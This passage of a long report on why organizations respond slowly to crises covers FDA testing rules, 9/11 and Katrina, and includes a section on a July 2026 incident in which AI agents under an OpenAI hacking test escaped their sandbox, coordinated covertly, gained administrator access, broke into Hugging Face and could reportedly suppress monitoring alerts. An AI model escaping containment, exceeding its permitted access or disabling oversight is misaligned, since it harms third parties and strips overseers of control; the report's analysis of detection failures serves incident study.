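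The task force did help in some ways. At its suggestion, the FDA had manufacturers include material in their kits for checking that a test worked, so laboratories did not have to find their own. FDA members also said that contacts they made through the task force helped them solve problems outside the meetings. However, this favorable account comes largely from interviews with eight FDA employees, and the better relationships did not lead to a count of working laboratories in February.

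### Two laboratories in Seattle

The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs from people with respiratory symptoms since before the pandemic. Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist who helped lead the study, wanted to test the swabs for the coronavirus. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that a CDC official told her on February 16 to check with the FDA. The FDA could not give approval because the study used a research laboratory without the CLIA certificate required to test patients. The participants also had not agreed to have their swabs tested for this virus.

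On February 25, the researchers began testing without permission. They soon found the virus in a local teenager who had not traveled recently, a sign that it was already spreading in the area. They reported the case to health officials, and federal officials then told them to stop testing.

Evans and Clayton write that officials ordered the study to stop on February 16 because it lacked FDA approval, but the newspaper's account suggests that the EUA rule was only one of several obstacles. CLIA, the system that Evans and Clayton prefer, would also have stopped the laboratory from reporting results to patients. The FDA's February 29 policy did not remove this obstacle, because it covered only laboratories with the right certificate.

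The University of Washington's clinical virology laboratory was certified, tested patients every day, and had developed its own coronavirus test. GQ reported in March 2020 that Alex Greninger, one of the laboratory's leaders, had emailed the FDA an application for emergency use authorization in February. The FDA told him to mail a paper copy as well, with the files on a disc or memory stick. The agency then asked him to show that the test did not react to the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. He asked the CDC for genetic material from the SARS virus, but the CDC refused because access was highly restricted.

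Brian Shirts, a laboratory director at the same university, later wrote that his laboratory had wanted to make tests that month but the FDA "told us to stop" (quoted in Evans and Clayton). The virology laboratory began testing patients on March 2, two days after the FDA changed its policy. This is the clearest evidence that the rule itself held back a laboratory that was ready. In February, the FDA also dropped its longstanding requirement for paper applications.

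Researchers from the flu study came into conflict with the FDA again in May. They had helped set up the Seattle Coronavirus Assessment Network, which had the state health department's approval to test swabs that people took at home. The program had run about 8,500 tests and found dozens of infections when the FDA told it to stop until it had an EUA, according to Gibbs and Javitt. The program had applied for one several weeks earlier. The FDA's looser policies did not cover samples taken at home, and the agency worried about the risks of home collection. By then the country had many authorized tests, but this program was looking for cases that doctors had missed.

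### South Korea's private tests

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first cases on January 20. On January 27, South Korean health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station, as Reuters reported in March 2020. They told the companies that the country needed a test quickly and promised fast approval. South Korea authorized the first company's test on February 4, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's test. South Korea authorized a second company's test on February 12.

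By mid-March, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people. American public and private laboratories had run about 60,000 tests, according to the same Reuters report. The United States had more than six times South Korea's population, so South Korea had done about 30 times as much testing per person.

South Korea required authorization too, and its first approval came no sooner than the FDA's. The important difference was that its government had asked many companies for tests before it knew which would work, so a fault in one kit would not have stopped testing nationwide. The FDA was also in contact with private developers in January and February but did not expect to need their tests so soon.

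After an outbreak of MERS in 2015 killed 38 people in South Korea and exposed a shortage of tests, the country created a way in 2016 to authorize tests in an emergency. The United States had held a similar power since 2004, so the law alone does not explain South Korea's speed. South Korean companies also had better reason than American ones to expect a market for their tests. From mid-February, a large cluster of infections in the city of Daegu gave South Korea an urgent reason to test, which makes comparing the two countries' testing totals less exact.

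### What happened when the rules loosened

The FDA's fear of bad tests proved justified. Of the first seven laboratories to use the February 29 policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with their tests' design or validation. The FDA later examined 125 EUA applications from laboratories and found such problems in 82 of them.

Gibbs and Javitt question how much these figures show. In their experience, a "validation issue" can mean an unclear or incomplete document, and the FDA did not establish how many of the 82 tests gave patients wrong results. Their objection is reasonable, but the FDA did eventually refuse to authorize several tests that laboratories had already been allowed to use, because the tests performed badly or the laboratories had not checked them properly. A false negative could send an infected person back to work or into a nursing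 home.

Antibody tests caused the most trouble. They detect signs of a past infection in the blood and cannot reliably diagnose a current one. The FDA thought they would mainly help researchers learn how far the virus had spread, so on March 16 it let companies sell them without applying for an emergency use authorization. A company only had to validate its test, notify the FDA and include certain information with the product.

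By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some worked poorly, and some came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or that the FDA had approved them. When the agency tightened the policy on May 4, only 12 antibody tests had been through an EUA review.

Even a fairly accurate antibody test could mislead people when few of them had been infected. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have had the virus, and everyone takes a test that detects 90 of them but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of the others. Those 495 false positives will make up about 85 percent of all positive results, and some of the people who receive them may take fewer precautions because they think they are immune.

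The FDA asked the National Cancer Institute to check antibody tests in its own laboratories. Officials described this as the first time the government had tested diagnostic products itself in order to regulate them. By early 2021, the agency had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for the tests examined there lacked adequate performance data. By July 2021, it had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from the list of those it allowed on the market, according to GAO. Two senior FDA officials wrote that the March policy had been "flawed".

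The looser rules for diagnostic tests also outlasted the emergency that had justified them. FDA officials said that by the fall of 2020, when nearly 300 tests had EUAs, they thought the risks of allowing unauthorized tests had begun to outweigh the benefits. But the agency did not start to phase out the policy until November 2021. At the end of September 2021, it was still allowing the use of 370 tests whose developers had applied for EUAs and were waiting for a decision, and it did not know how many of those tests were in use.

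Part of the reason was the volume of work. The FDA's microbiology reviewers normally handled about 100 test applications a year, but from March to May 2020 they received more than 100 a month. One lead reviewer estimated that 80 percent needed revision. The average time to review and decide on an application rose from 3 days in March 2020 to 65 days by December 2021, even though the agency had tripled the staff working on them. Reviewing every laboratory's test before use would have made the early queue worse.

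The evidence against loosening the rules is strongest for antibody tests that companies sold widely without later review. It is weaker for the February 29 policy, which required a laboratory to validate its test first and send the data to the FDA within weeks. Authorization did not guarantee quality either, since the faulty CDC kit had an EUA. The FDA's review of the test's design and data could not reveal a fault that arose during manufacturing.

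Nobody has measured how many infections the extra tests prevented or how many the inaccurate ones caused. But in February, patients who couldn't get an imperfect test often couldn't get any test, and a policy like the one of February 29 could have started up to 25 days earlier. By the fall, patients had authorized tests available, so there was much less reason to accept an unreviewed one.

### Rules for starting and stopping

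The HHS Office of Inspector General made six recommendations in 2022, and the FDA agreed with all of them:

- Review its guidance on EUA applications, including the policies that let developers start before a review.
- Prepare application templates for new diseases in advance.
- Let developers submit and track applications online.
- Give inexperienced developers more help.
- Set up formal lines of communication with laboratories.
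- Work with other agencies on a national testing strategy.

For the last of these, the inspector general suggested that the government consider certifying laboratories before an emergency so they could use their own validated tests without an EUA. This would address both sides of the dispute, because the government would check laboratories' competence while it had time to do so carefully. The inspector general also suggested signing contracts with manufacturers in advance and having the government validate new tests itself, so developers would not each have to search for scarce samples.

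GAO's only recommendation was that the FDA decide in advance when to start and stop allowing unauthorized tests in an emergency. The FDA responded in September 2025 with *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025), which describes the factors it intends to assess when making that decision. The nonbinding guidance should make the agency quicker to consider the question, but officials will still have to decide while an outbreak is spreading.

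### The law after the 2025 ruling

The government changed its position on laboratory-developed tests several times during the pandemic. In August 2020, the health department announced that the FDA could not require approval or EUAs for these tests without making a formal rule. The department's top lawyer had argued in an internal memo that the FDA's approach violated the law on how agencies make rules. In October, the FDA stopped reviewing EUA applications from laboratories, even from those that wanted an EUA for its legal protection. In November, the department ordered it to resume. A year later, under a new president, the department withdrew the August 2020 policy, and the FDA again expected laboratories to have an EUA before using a new COVID-19 test.

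Congress considered a bill that would have given the FDA clear authority over laboratory-developed tests, but left it out of a larger law in 2022. The FDA then issued its own formal rule. The final version, published in May 2024, would have phased in device requirements for most of these tests over four years. Two groups representing laboratories and their specialists sued.

On March 31, 2025, federal judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule, as Papagiannopoulos recounts in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. He held that laboratory-developed tests are not "devices" under the law and that the FDA had exceeded its authority, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The FDA did not appeal and formally rescinded the rule that September.

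The ruling seems to support the laboratories' side of the February 2020 dispute, although the case concerned the 2024 rule, not emergency powers, and no appeals court has considered the question. The FDA can issue EUAs only for drugs, devices and biological products, so if a laboratory's own test is none of these, the agency has no obvious basis for requiring an EUA. Without that requirement, the University of Washington's laboratory could have started testing as soon as it had validated its test, though the Seattle Flu Study would still have needed a CLIA certificate.

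The FDA can also still influence these tests by regulating the kits, chemicals and some of the software that laboratories buy, according to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026). The law firm expects the agency to use these powers sparingly, partly to avoid another lawsuit. A laboratory might also want an EUA even if it did not need one, since legal protection could again depend on having one.

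In May 2026, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced a bill that would state in law that laboratory-developed tests are not devices and make CMS responsible for them under a stronger version of CLIA. Covington (2026) calls it the first proposal in Congress on regulating diagnostic tests since the ruling. The bill would also set requirements for validating tests and monitoring them in use. These requirements could replace some of the protection patients lost with the FDA's rule, but CMS would need a quick way to apply them to a test for a new disease.

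## How the July 2026 break-in by AI agents was detected and traced

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, such as running programs or using websites. OpenAI did not know for more than a week that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and the two companies found out a week later, when they compared lists of stolen credentials.

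| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 8–9 | | Agents under test reach the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break in; staff detect and contain the intrusion | Nobody notices |
| July 16 | The company announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement | |
| July 17 | | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | | A monitoring alert leads staff to stop the hacking test |
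| July 20 | Staff confirm that they had already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
| July 21 | | The company admits that its models were responsible |
| July 23–29 | | Staff shut down the research models involved |

Published accounts give different starting dates because they start from different events. OpenAI's logs show agents on the internet just after midnight Universal Time on July 8. A Reuters timeline, summarized by The Decoder, dates the first escape attempts to July 9. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11.

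### Three warnings before the break-in

In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI described several signs of trouble that its staff had seen earlier. In May, agents began leaving one another messages on an internal server, and by May 26 some had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but OpenAI described no response.

On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

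Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it failed. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, blocked the flaws they had found and reported them to the company that makes the software. The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents were on the internet again.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. But responders had found it on June 27, a week before the server failed. The news was therefore slow to reach those leaders, and the advice to let the test continue delayed a decision further.

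OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but a likely one is that the test asked agents to hack, so signs of hacking looked normal. OpenAI also concluded that behavior like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams. In July, responders treated the problem as a security breach, and the fixes OpenAI reports secured the server but did not address why the agents had attacked it.

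The delay after June 27 was organizational, because under a different rule the same responders could have used the same evidence to stop the test two weeks before the break-in. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company's monitoring must now alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, and unresolved problems automatically pause the work. That might not have helped on June 27, since responders had looked into the alert and could have considered it resolved. Another planned change seems more useful. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviors that staff must report upward, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, and is clarifying who can pause a test.

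Stopping that one test might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI was running other tests, and the research model that later did most of the hacking had developed similar behavior during training. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. OpenAI's best chance of prevention would have been a pause long enough to investigate the message board, but nobody can know whether the investigators would have understood what they found.

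### From the break-in to the admission

The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday and spread through its systems over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts. It also reports that the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company's response.

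Hugging Face then tried to reconstruct the attack by having AI models analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safety filters on commercial models blocked many of the requests because they could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from someone planning one. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The team switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It said the work would normally take days, but did not report how much time it had lost to the blocked requests.

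When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it knew that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents but not which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had said the system appeared to be built on tools for security research. Someone who knew what OpenAI's responders had found on June 27 and July 5 might have recognized the pattern, but OpenAI does not report that anyone did.

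Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up a clue pointing to OpenAI: the network name of the OpenAI server that the agents had used. It is unclear from the published accounts when Hugging Face found the name and whether it recognized it. If it already had the name on July 17, discussing the attacker instead of OpenAI's data that day could have revealed the link three days sooner.

OpenAI's breakthrough came from a separate attack on July 19, when agents in the hacking test broke into OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 Universal Time, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Some of that day's agents had regained administrator access with material left over from the earlier activity. If OpenAI had discovered the first break-in sooner and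 cleaned up after it, at least part of the second attack might have failed.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its models' role on July 21.

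Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running on July 20. Staff reported the research models shut down by July 23, three days after finding the link. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all remaining training and use of the model that had done most of the hacking. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29.

Some other victims also had to wait for news. In late July, about a week after the link emerged, OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts on four online services and that it would notify the services' owners, Forlini reported.

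### How long each step took

OpenAI's time stamps make it possible to measure its response to the break-in, though they do not separate passing on the news from deciding.

| Delay | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | July 11, 04:38: agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face server | July 19, 12:03: alert | 8 days, 7 hours |
| Passing on and deciding | July 19, 12:03 | July 19, 17:37: responders begin stopping the test | 5 hours, 34 minutes |
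| Carrying out | July 19, 17:37 | July 23: staff report the research models shut down | About 4 days |

By this measure, noticing the break-in took most of the time. But these figures leave out the earlier warnings, so they make OpenAI's decision-making look better than it was. Counting from the June 27 alert, OpenAI took 22 days to stop the hacking test for good, even though its monitoring had worked on the first day. The first measure is fairer for judging how OpenAI responded to the break-in, while the second is more useful for understanding why the break-in happened.

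Hugging Face was much faster, detecting and containing the intrusion within about two days of the agents' arrival. It had an advantage because the agents were attacking its own servers, while OpenAI would have had to pick out their activity from many tests running at once.

*Reuters*' account of these events differs slightly from OpenAI's. People familiar with the investigation told *Reuters* that OpenAI did not notice the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been told, and that the companies first discussed it around July 20 (Paganini, 2026). OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

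OpenAI's later report supports the main point. It dates the first contact to July 17, but Reuters' sources may not have counted a customer's inquiry as a discussion of the attack. The report also reveals that staff had noticed the agents' behavior weeks earlier and let the tests continue, which makes OpenAI look worse.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. The company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze only the agents' behavior from July 7 to July 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period leaves out the warnings of May and June and all of OpenAI's response after July 19. The main evidence for those is OpenAI's own review. Its precise time stamps and embarrassing admissions make it more credible than most such reviews, but OpenAI chose what to include.

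### What the authorities did

Hugging Face had told law enforcement agencies about the break-in by July 16 but did not name them in its announcement. Reuters' sources said the FBI was among them. On July 29, Forlini wrote that it was still unclear whether and when Hugging Face had informed the FBI, which declined to comment.

It is also unclear from the published accounts what the FBI did next. The FBI could have contacted OpenAI before July 20 if it had the name of OpenAI's server, but there is no public evidence that Hugging Face shared the name or that the FBI contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says it discovered the link through its own alert and its exchange with Hugging Face.

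Even less is known about how the federal agencies that deal with cybersecurity and AI responded. DHS is supposed to help the victims of serious cyberattacks, largely through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, security consultants, researchers and affected companies, but no government agency. Agencies may still have worked privately or dealt only with Hugging Face.

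Congress and the states responded to OpenAI's admission mostly by asking for information. On August 3, a House cybersecurity panel asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company that month to demand more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24.

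The states had limited information. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. According to OpenAI, the model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The distinction matters because rules for public products may not cover a model that only a company's own researchers use.

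Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation with a letter to Altman dated September 9. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited "new, disturbing evidence". He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of October 1, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026).

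California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some influence over OpenAI because he had approved its restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments. By early September 2026, he was investigating the break-in and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. It is unclear what that early involvement was.

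Bonta sued on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's admission. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also called it one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

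The suit came sooner than a new law could have, but far too late to affect the response. It was unclear which existing laws applied. KQED reported that the incident had slipped past California's AI law, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear answer on who is liable when an agent hacks someone without being told to. In December, House Democrats signaled plans to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

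### Similar incidents and the limits of the case

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9. These dates do not show whether Anthropic noticed its models' behavior sooner than OpenAI did, because that depends on when each incident happened and when Anthropic found it.

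The Hugging Face break-in did little lasting damage. The agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result, which may have limited the damage.

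OpenAI's slowness also did not prolong the intrusion, which Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI's alert. A victim with weaker defenses might have had to wait for OpenAI to notice. Most of the delay was inside one company, and no public agency had to stop the agents, so the case is poor evidence of how quickly the government would act in a larger emergency.

OpenAI also cannot rely on its monitoring to alert it to another break-in. According to Boone's account of the California suit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

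## The mechanisms of delay that the cases share and where they differ

The crises ran at very different speeds. United 93 crashed 35 minutes after hijackers attacked the crew, while evidence about two al Qaeda suspects remained in CIA files for more than a year and a half. The table compares the cases by the four delays, with the longest in each case in bold.

| Case | Noticing | Passing on | Deciding | Carrying out |
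|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Mihdhar and Hazmi | Weeks at most | **595 days** | 1 day | 19 days, unfinished |
| Fighters for United 93 | 4–6 minutes | 2 minutes or less | **29 minutes, no decision** | Never began |
| Levee breaches in New Orleans | Unknown | **About 21 hours** | See next row | See next row |
| Buses for the Superdome | Need known before the storm | Less than a day | At once | **More than 2½ days** |
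| The CDC's faulty test kit | 2 days | Same day | **18 days** | Up to 2 days |
| Permission for other laboratories to test | 2 days | **13 days** | 8 days | 2 days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | **8 days** | 5½ hours, including deciding | See left | About 4 days |

Noticing was the longest stage only in the OpenAI case, and even that depends on the date from which the delay is measured. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts the June 27 alert among the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on, and from that date deciding took longest, at 22 days. But Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents were hijacking Hugging Face user accounts and looking for flaws in the site as early as May, which would add almost two months to the time OpenAI took to notice. Forlini reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's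 president, told reporters that models had gained so many capabilities that people could lose track of any one of them.

In the other cases, someone in a responsible organization knew of the problem early. Eight mechanisms account for most of the delay that followed, and in some cases several operated at once.

### How information stops moving

Some information stays with a person who has no duty to pass it on. At the New York meeting in June 2001, a CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa but thought he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions. The CDC knew in February 2020 that only seven public health laboratories could use its test, but the FDA found out only when it asked. OpenAI is now listing the behaviors that staff must report upward, which suggests that the employees who saw the agents' message board in May had no clear duty to report it. The levee reports do not fit this pattern,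 because the Homeland Security operations center existed to pass on such news. The CIA's silence in January 2000 does not fit either, because its officers were supposed to nominate suspected terrorists for the watchlist.

Other people wait to be asked, usually because they see their job as serving whoever makes the request. In late 1999, intelligence officials had only first names for the men traveling to Kuala Lumpur. According to the 9/11 Commission, if someone had asked the NSA to identify them, its analysts would quickly have found Hazmi's likely full name in its database. The State Department could then have found that he had received an American visa in Jeddah at almost the same time as Mihdhar. FEMA staff similarly waited for requests during Katrina. The CDC did not wait in January 2020, and neither did South Korea's health officials.

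A problem can lack a clear owner when many people know about it, because each can assume that someone else is handling it. On January 14, 2000, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit told his superiors that officers were still tracking the suspects, but the commission found no evidence that anyone had tracked them after they disappeared in Bangkok. He later said he had not thought it was his job to direct the case. James Pavitt, who ran the agency's operations, said everyone involved was responsible.

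Even a direct order can go unfulfilled if nobody thinks they are responsible for carrying it out. In December 1998, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote to senior officials that "we are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The NSA's director thought the memo was meant for the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. The same problem occurred in 2009, when analysts could see the reports about the underwear bomber but nobody followed them up. Hugging Face didn't have this problem in its response because it was defending its own servers.

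### How rules add time

FBI staff read the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations more strictly than its text required, and the Department of Homeland Security did the same with the Catastrophic Incident Annex. But in the case of United 93, the officials who told Cleveland's controllers to leave the request for fighters to their superiors were following the hijack protocol as it stood. Someone with enough authority can correct a misreading in minutes, but agencies have to rewrite a bad protocol before the emergency.

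Emergency rules can also add steps that people would not face on an ordinary day. The clearest example is the FDA's authorization requirement for hospital laboratories' own tests. The hijack protocol sent requests through two chains of command, while a supervisor in Boston could phone an air base. Even the annex might have had this effect, since *A Failure of Initiative* concluded that, as written, it would have delayed the active-duty military response if anyone had invoked it. In contrast, no emergency rule held up the search for Mihdhar.

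Depending on a single supplier causes delay only when the supplier fails. Only the COVID-19 case clearly shows this mechanism, and there the FDA's rule made it worse. During Katrina, the Transportation Department also relied on one contractor for buses, but the contractor found them quickly once it had an order. After commercial AI models refused to analyze the July attack, Hugging Face advised others to have a tested model on their own computers before they need it.

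### Doubt and routine

An official who waits for confirmation has a report and could act on it, but wants a second source or more detail first. The operations center did this with the levees, and the CDC did something similar while it looked for the cause of the kit's failure. Doubt played no part in the Mihdhar case, since nobody at the CIA questioned whether he had a visa.

Urgent work can also end up in a routine queue. FBI headquarters labeled its request to find Mihdhar "Routine", and the operations center put news of the levees into reports that came out every 12 hours. Hugging Face may have had the same problem. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, the company's defenses blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days, but nobody reacted, and the system that finally recognized the attack failed to get the staff's attention.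 Kaspersky sells security products, so it has an interest in such lessons, but Hugging Face's decision to change its alerts supports the account. There is no sign that the news about United 93 waited in a queue, since it reached FAA headquarters within two minutes.

### What a delay costs when harm doubles

The length of a delay says little about its cost unless one also knows how fast the harm was growing. If a harm doubles every T days, a delay of d days multiplies it by:

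2^(d/T)

Suppose infections double every 3 days and the response comes 24 days late, which is about how long the FDA's rule kept hospital laboratories from using their own tests. Infections double 8 times in that period, and 2^8 = 256, so an outbreak of 100 infections becomes one of 25,600. Halving the delay to 12 days would reduce the multiplier to 16. The last 3 days add slightly more infections than the first 21 combined, so acting is worthwhile even after a long delay.

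The multiplier is very sensitive to the doubling time. If infections doubled every 6 days, the same 24-day delay would multiply them by 16.

The formula also assumes that the response stops all growth, which testing alone cannot do. If earlier testing had only slowed the outbreak, so that infections doubled every 4 days instead of every 3, they would still have grown 64-fold in 24 days. The delay would then have made the outbreak 4 times larger, not 256 times. Doubling also slows as people become immune or avoid one another, and 10 million infections could not multiply by 256 in a country of about 330 million people.

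The harm in the other cases did not double. A hijacked airliner does most of its damage at one moment, so a delay does little harm unless it lasts past the last chance to intercept the plane. Much of the 595 days in the Mihdhar case might have done no harm if the FBI had started its search months before the attacks. People at the Superdome suffered more with each day they waited, so halving the delay would have roughly halved the harm.

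### How sure an official needs to be

Waiting for confirmation is sometimes right, and a simple rule shows when. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avert if the threat is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting averts an average loss of p × L, so it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or:

p > C/L

Suppose, using invented figures, that sending buses and boats to a city costs $2 million and would avert $100 million of harm if the levees have broken. Sending them is then worthwhile once the probability of a breach passes a threshold of 2 percent. An official who waits to be 90 percent sure is requiring a probability 45 times as high as the threshold. An official who acts exactly at the threshold will, on average, be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still break even, because 50 responses cost $100 million and one of them averts $100 million of harm. If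 the response would avert only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 4 percent.

How much evidence officials need before acting depends on the action as well as the threat. A phone call about the levees would have taken almost no effort, so one credible report was enough to justify it. Shooting down an airliner by mistake would kill everyone on board, so pilots and commanders needed to be far more certain. It therefore makes sense to take easy, low-risk steps immediately and look for confirmation before taking steps that would do serious harm if the report were wrong.

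False alarms make people trust the next warning less, which is justified up to a point. Suppose a source's record suggests that one alarm in ten is real. After n more false alarms, a reasonable estimate is 1 in (10 + n). Three more would lower the estimate from 10 percent to about 7.7 percent, and 40 would lower it to the 2 percent threshold. But people may lose trust much sooner. American forces had three alerts in 1941 before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December, according to the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* describes how such false alarms lowered the country's guard.

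False alarms can also make it harder and riskier for officials to act. Residents who have evacuated twice unnecessarily may refuse to leave the third time, and officials who ordered those evacuations may lose their jobs.

The rule is also weak because it considers one warning at a time. Richard Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that the government received tens of thousands of terrorism warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. Spending $2 million on each of 10,000 warnings would cost $20 billion. Agencies therefore need a quick and cheap way to sort warnings, and they cannot avoid spending some time checking them.

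### What the fast responses had in common

Most of the people who acted fastest did not need anyone's permission. Coast Guard crews had standing authority to rescue people, and Ben Sliney of the FAA could order every aircraft to land. Both were doing familiar work on a larger scale. The person who decided was close to those who knew what was happening and those who would carry out the decision, which shortened several delays at once.

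Earlier agreements, such as the states' mutual aid compact, could remove the need for permission, and personal relationships also helped. Mike Ford, who owned three nursing homes in Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana, moved his patients out before Katrina, which the House committee credited to his long working relationship with the parish's emergency director. The committee found that Governor Kathleen Blanco and Mayor Ray Nagin had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall but did not order a mandatory evacuation of New Orleans until 19 hours before it.

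A few people acted without waiting for permission. Gregory Henderson, a pathologist, took medicines from New Orleans pharmacies with the help of police officers and set up clinics in downtown hotels. Boston's air traffic controllers bypassed the hijack protocol.

The millennium alert of December 1999 is perhaps the most revealing fast response, because it involved the same agencies that failed in 2001, working under the same laws. Jordan had arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings, and a US customs agent had caught Ahmed Ressam at the Canadian border. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, passed on a great deal of information, and some intelligence reached local police and airport managers who had never seen such material. According to the 9/11 Commission, this changed mainly because people were already nervous about computer failures at the new year, and because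 the arrests were widely reported, so everyone knew the threat was real. The warnings in the summer of 2001 were just as alarming to those who saw them, but they were secret.

Attention from the public and senior officials can therefore overcome several of the mechanisms for a few weeks, but it can also exhaust staff. The head of the bin Laden unit acknowledged that his overworked staff might have let up in January 2000, after the long hours of the millennium alert. The CIA lost track of Mihdhar that month.

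Officials with the authority to act on the spot could respond quickly, but their decisions could still be wrong. The FEMA official who pulled the medical team out of the Superdome had that authority and acted at once on a false report of a riot.

### Were the signals as clear as they look now?

The warnings that mattered in these crises are easy to pick out in hindsight. In a 1962 book on the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of relevant intelligence, but that it was buried among reports pointing elsewhere. She wrote that a signal is always clear after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

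Her book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, as he recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making*. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, he gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome, while each of four other groups read that a different outcome had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

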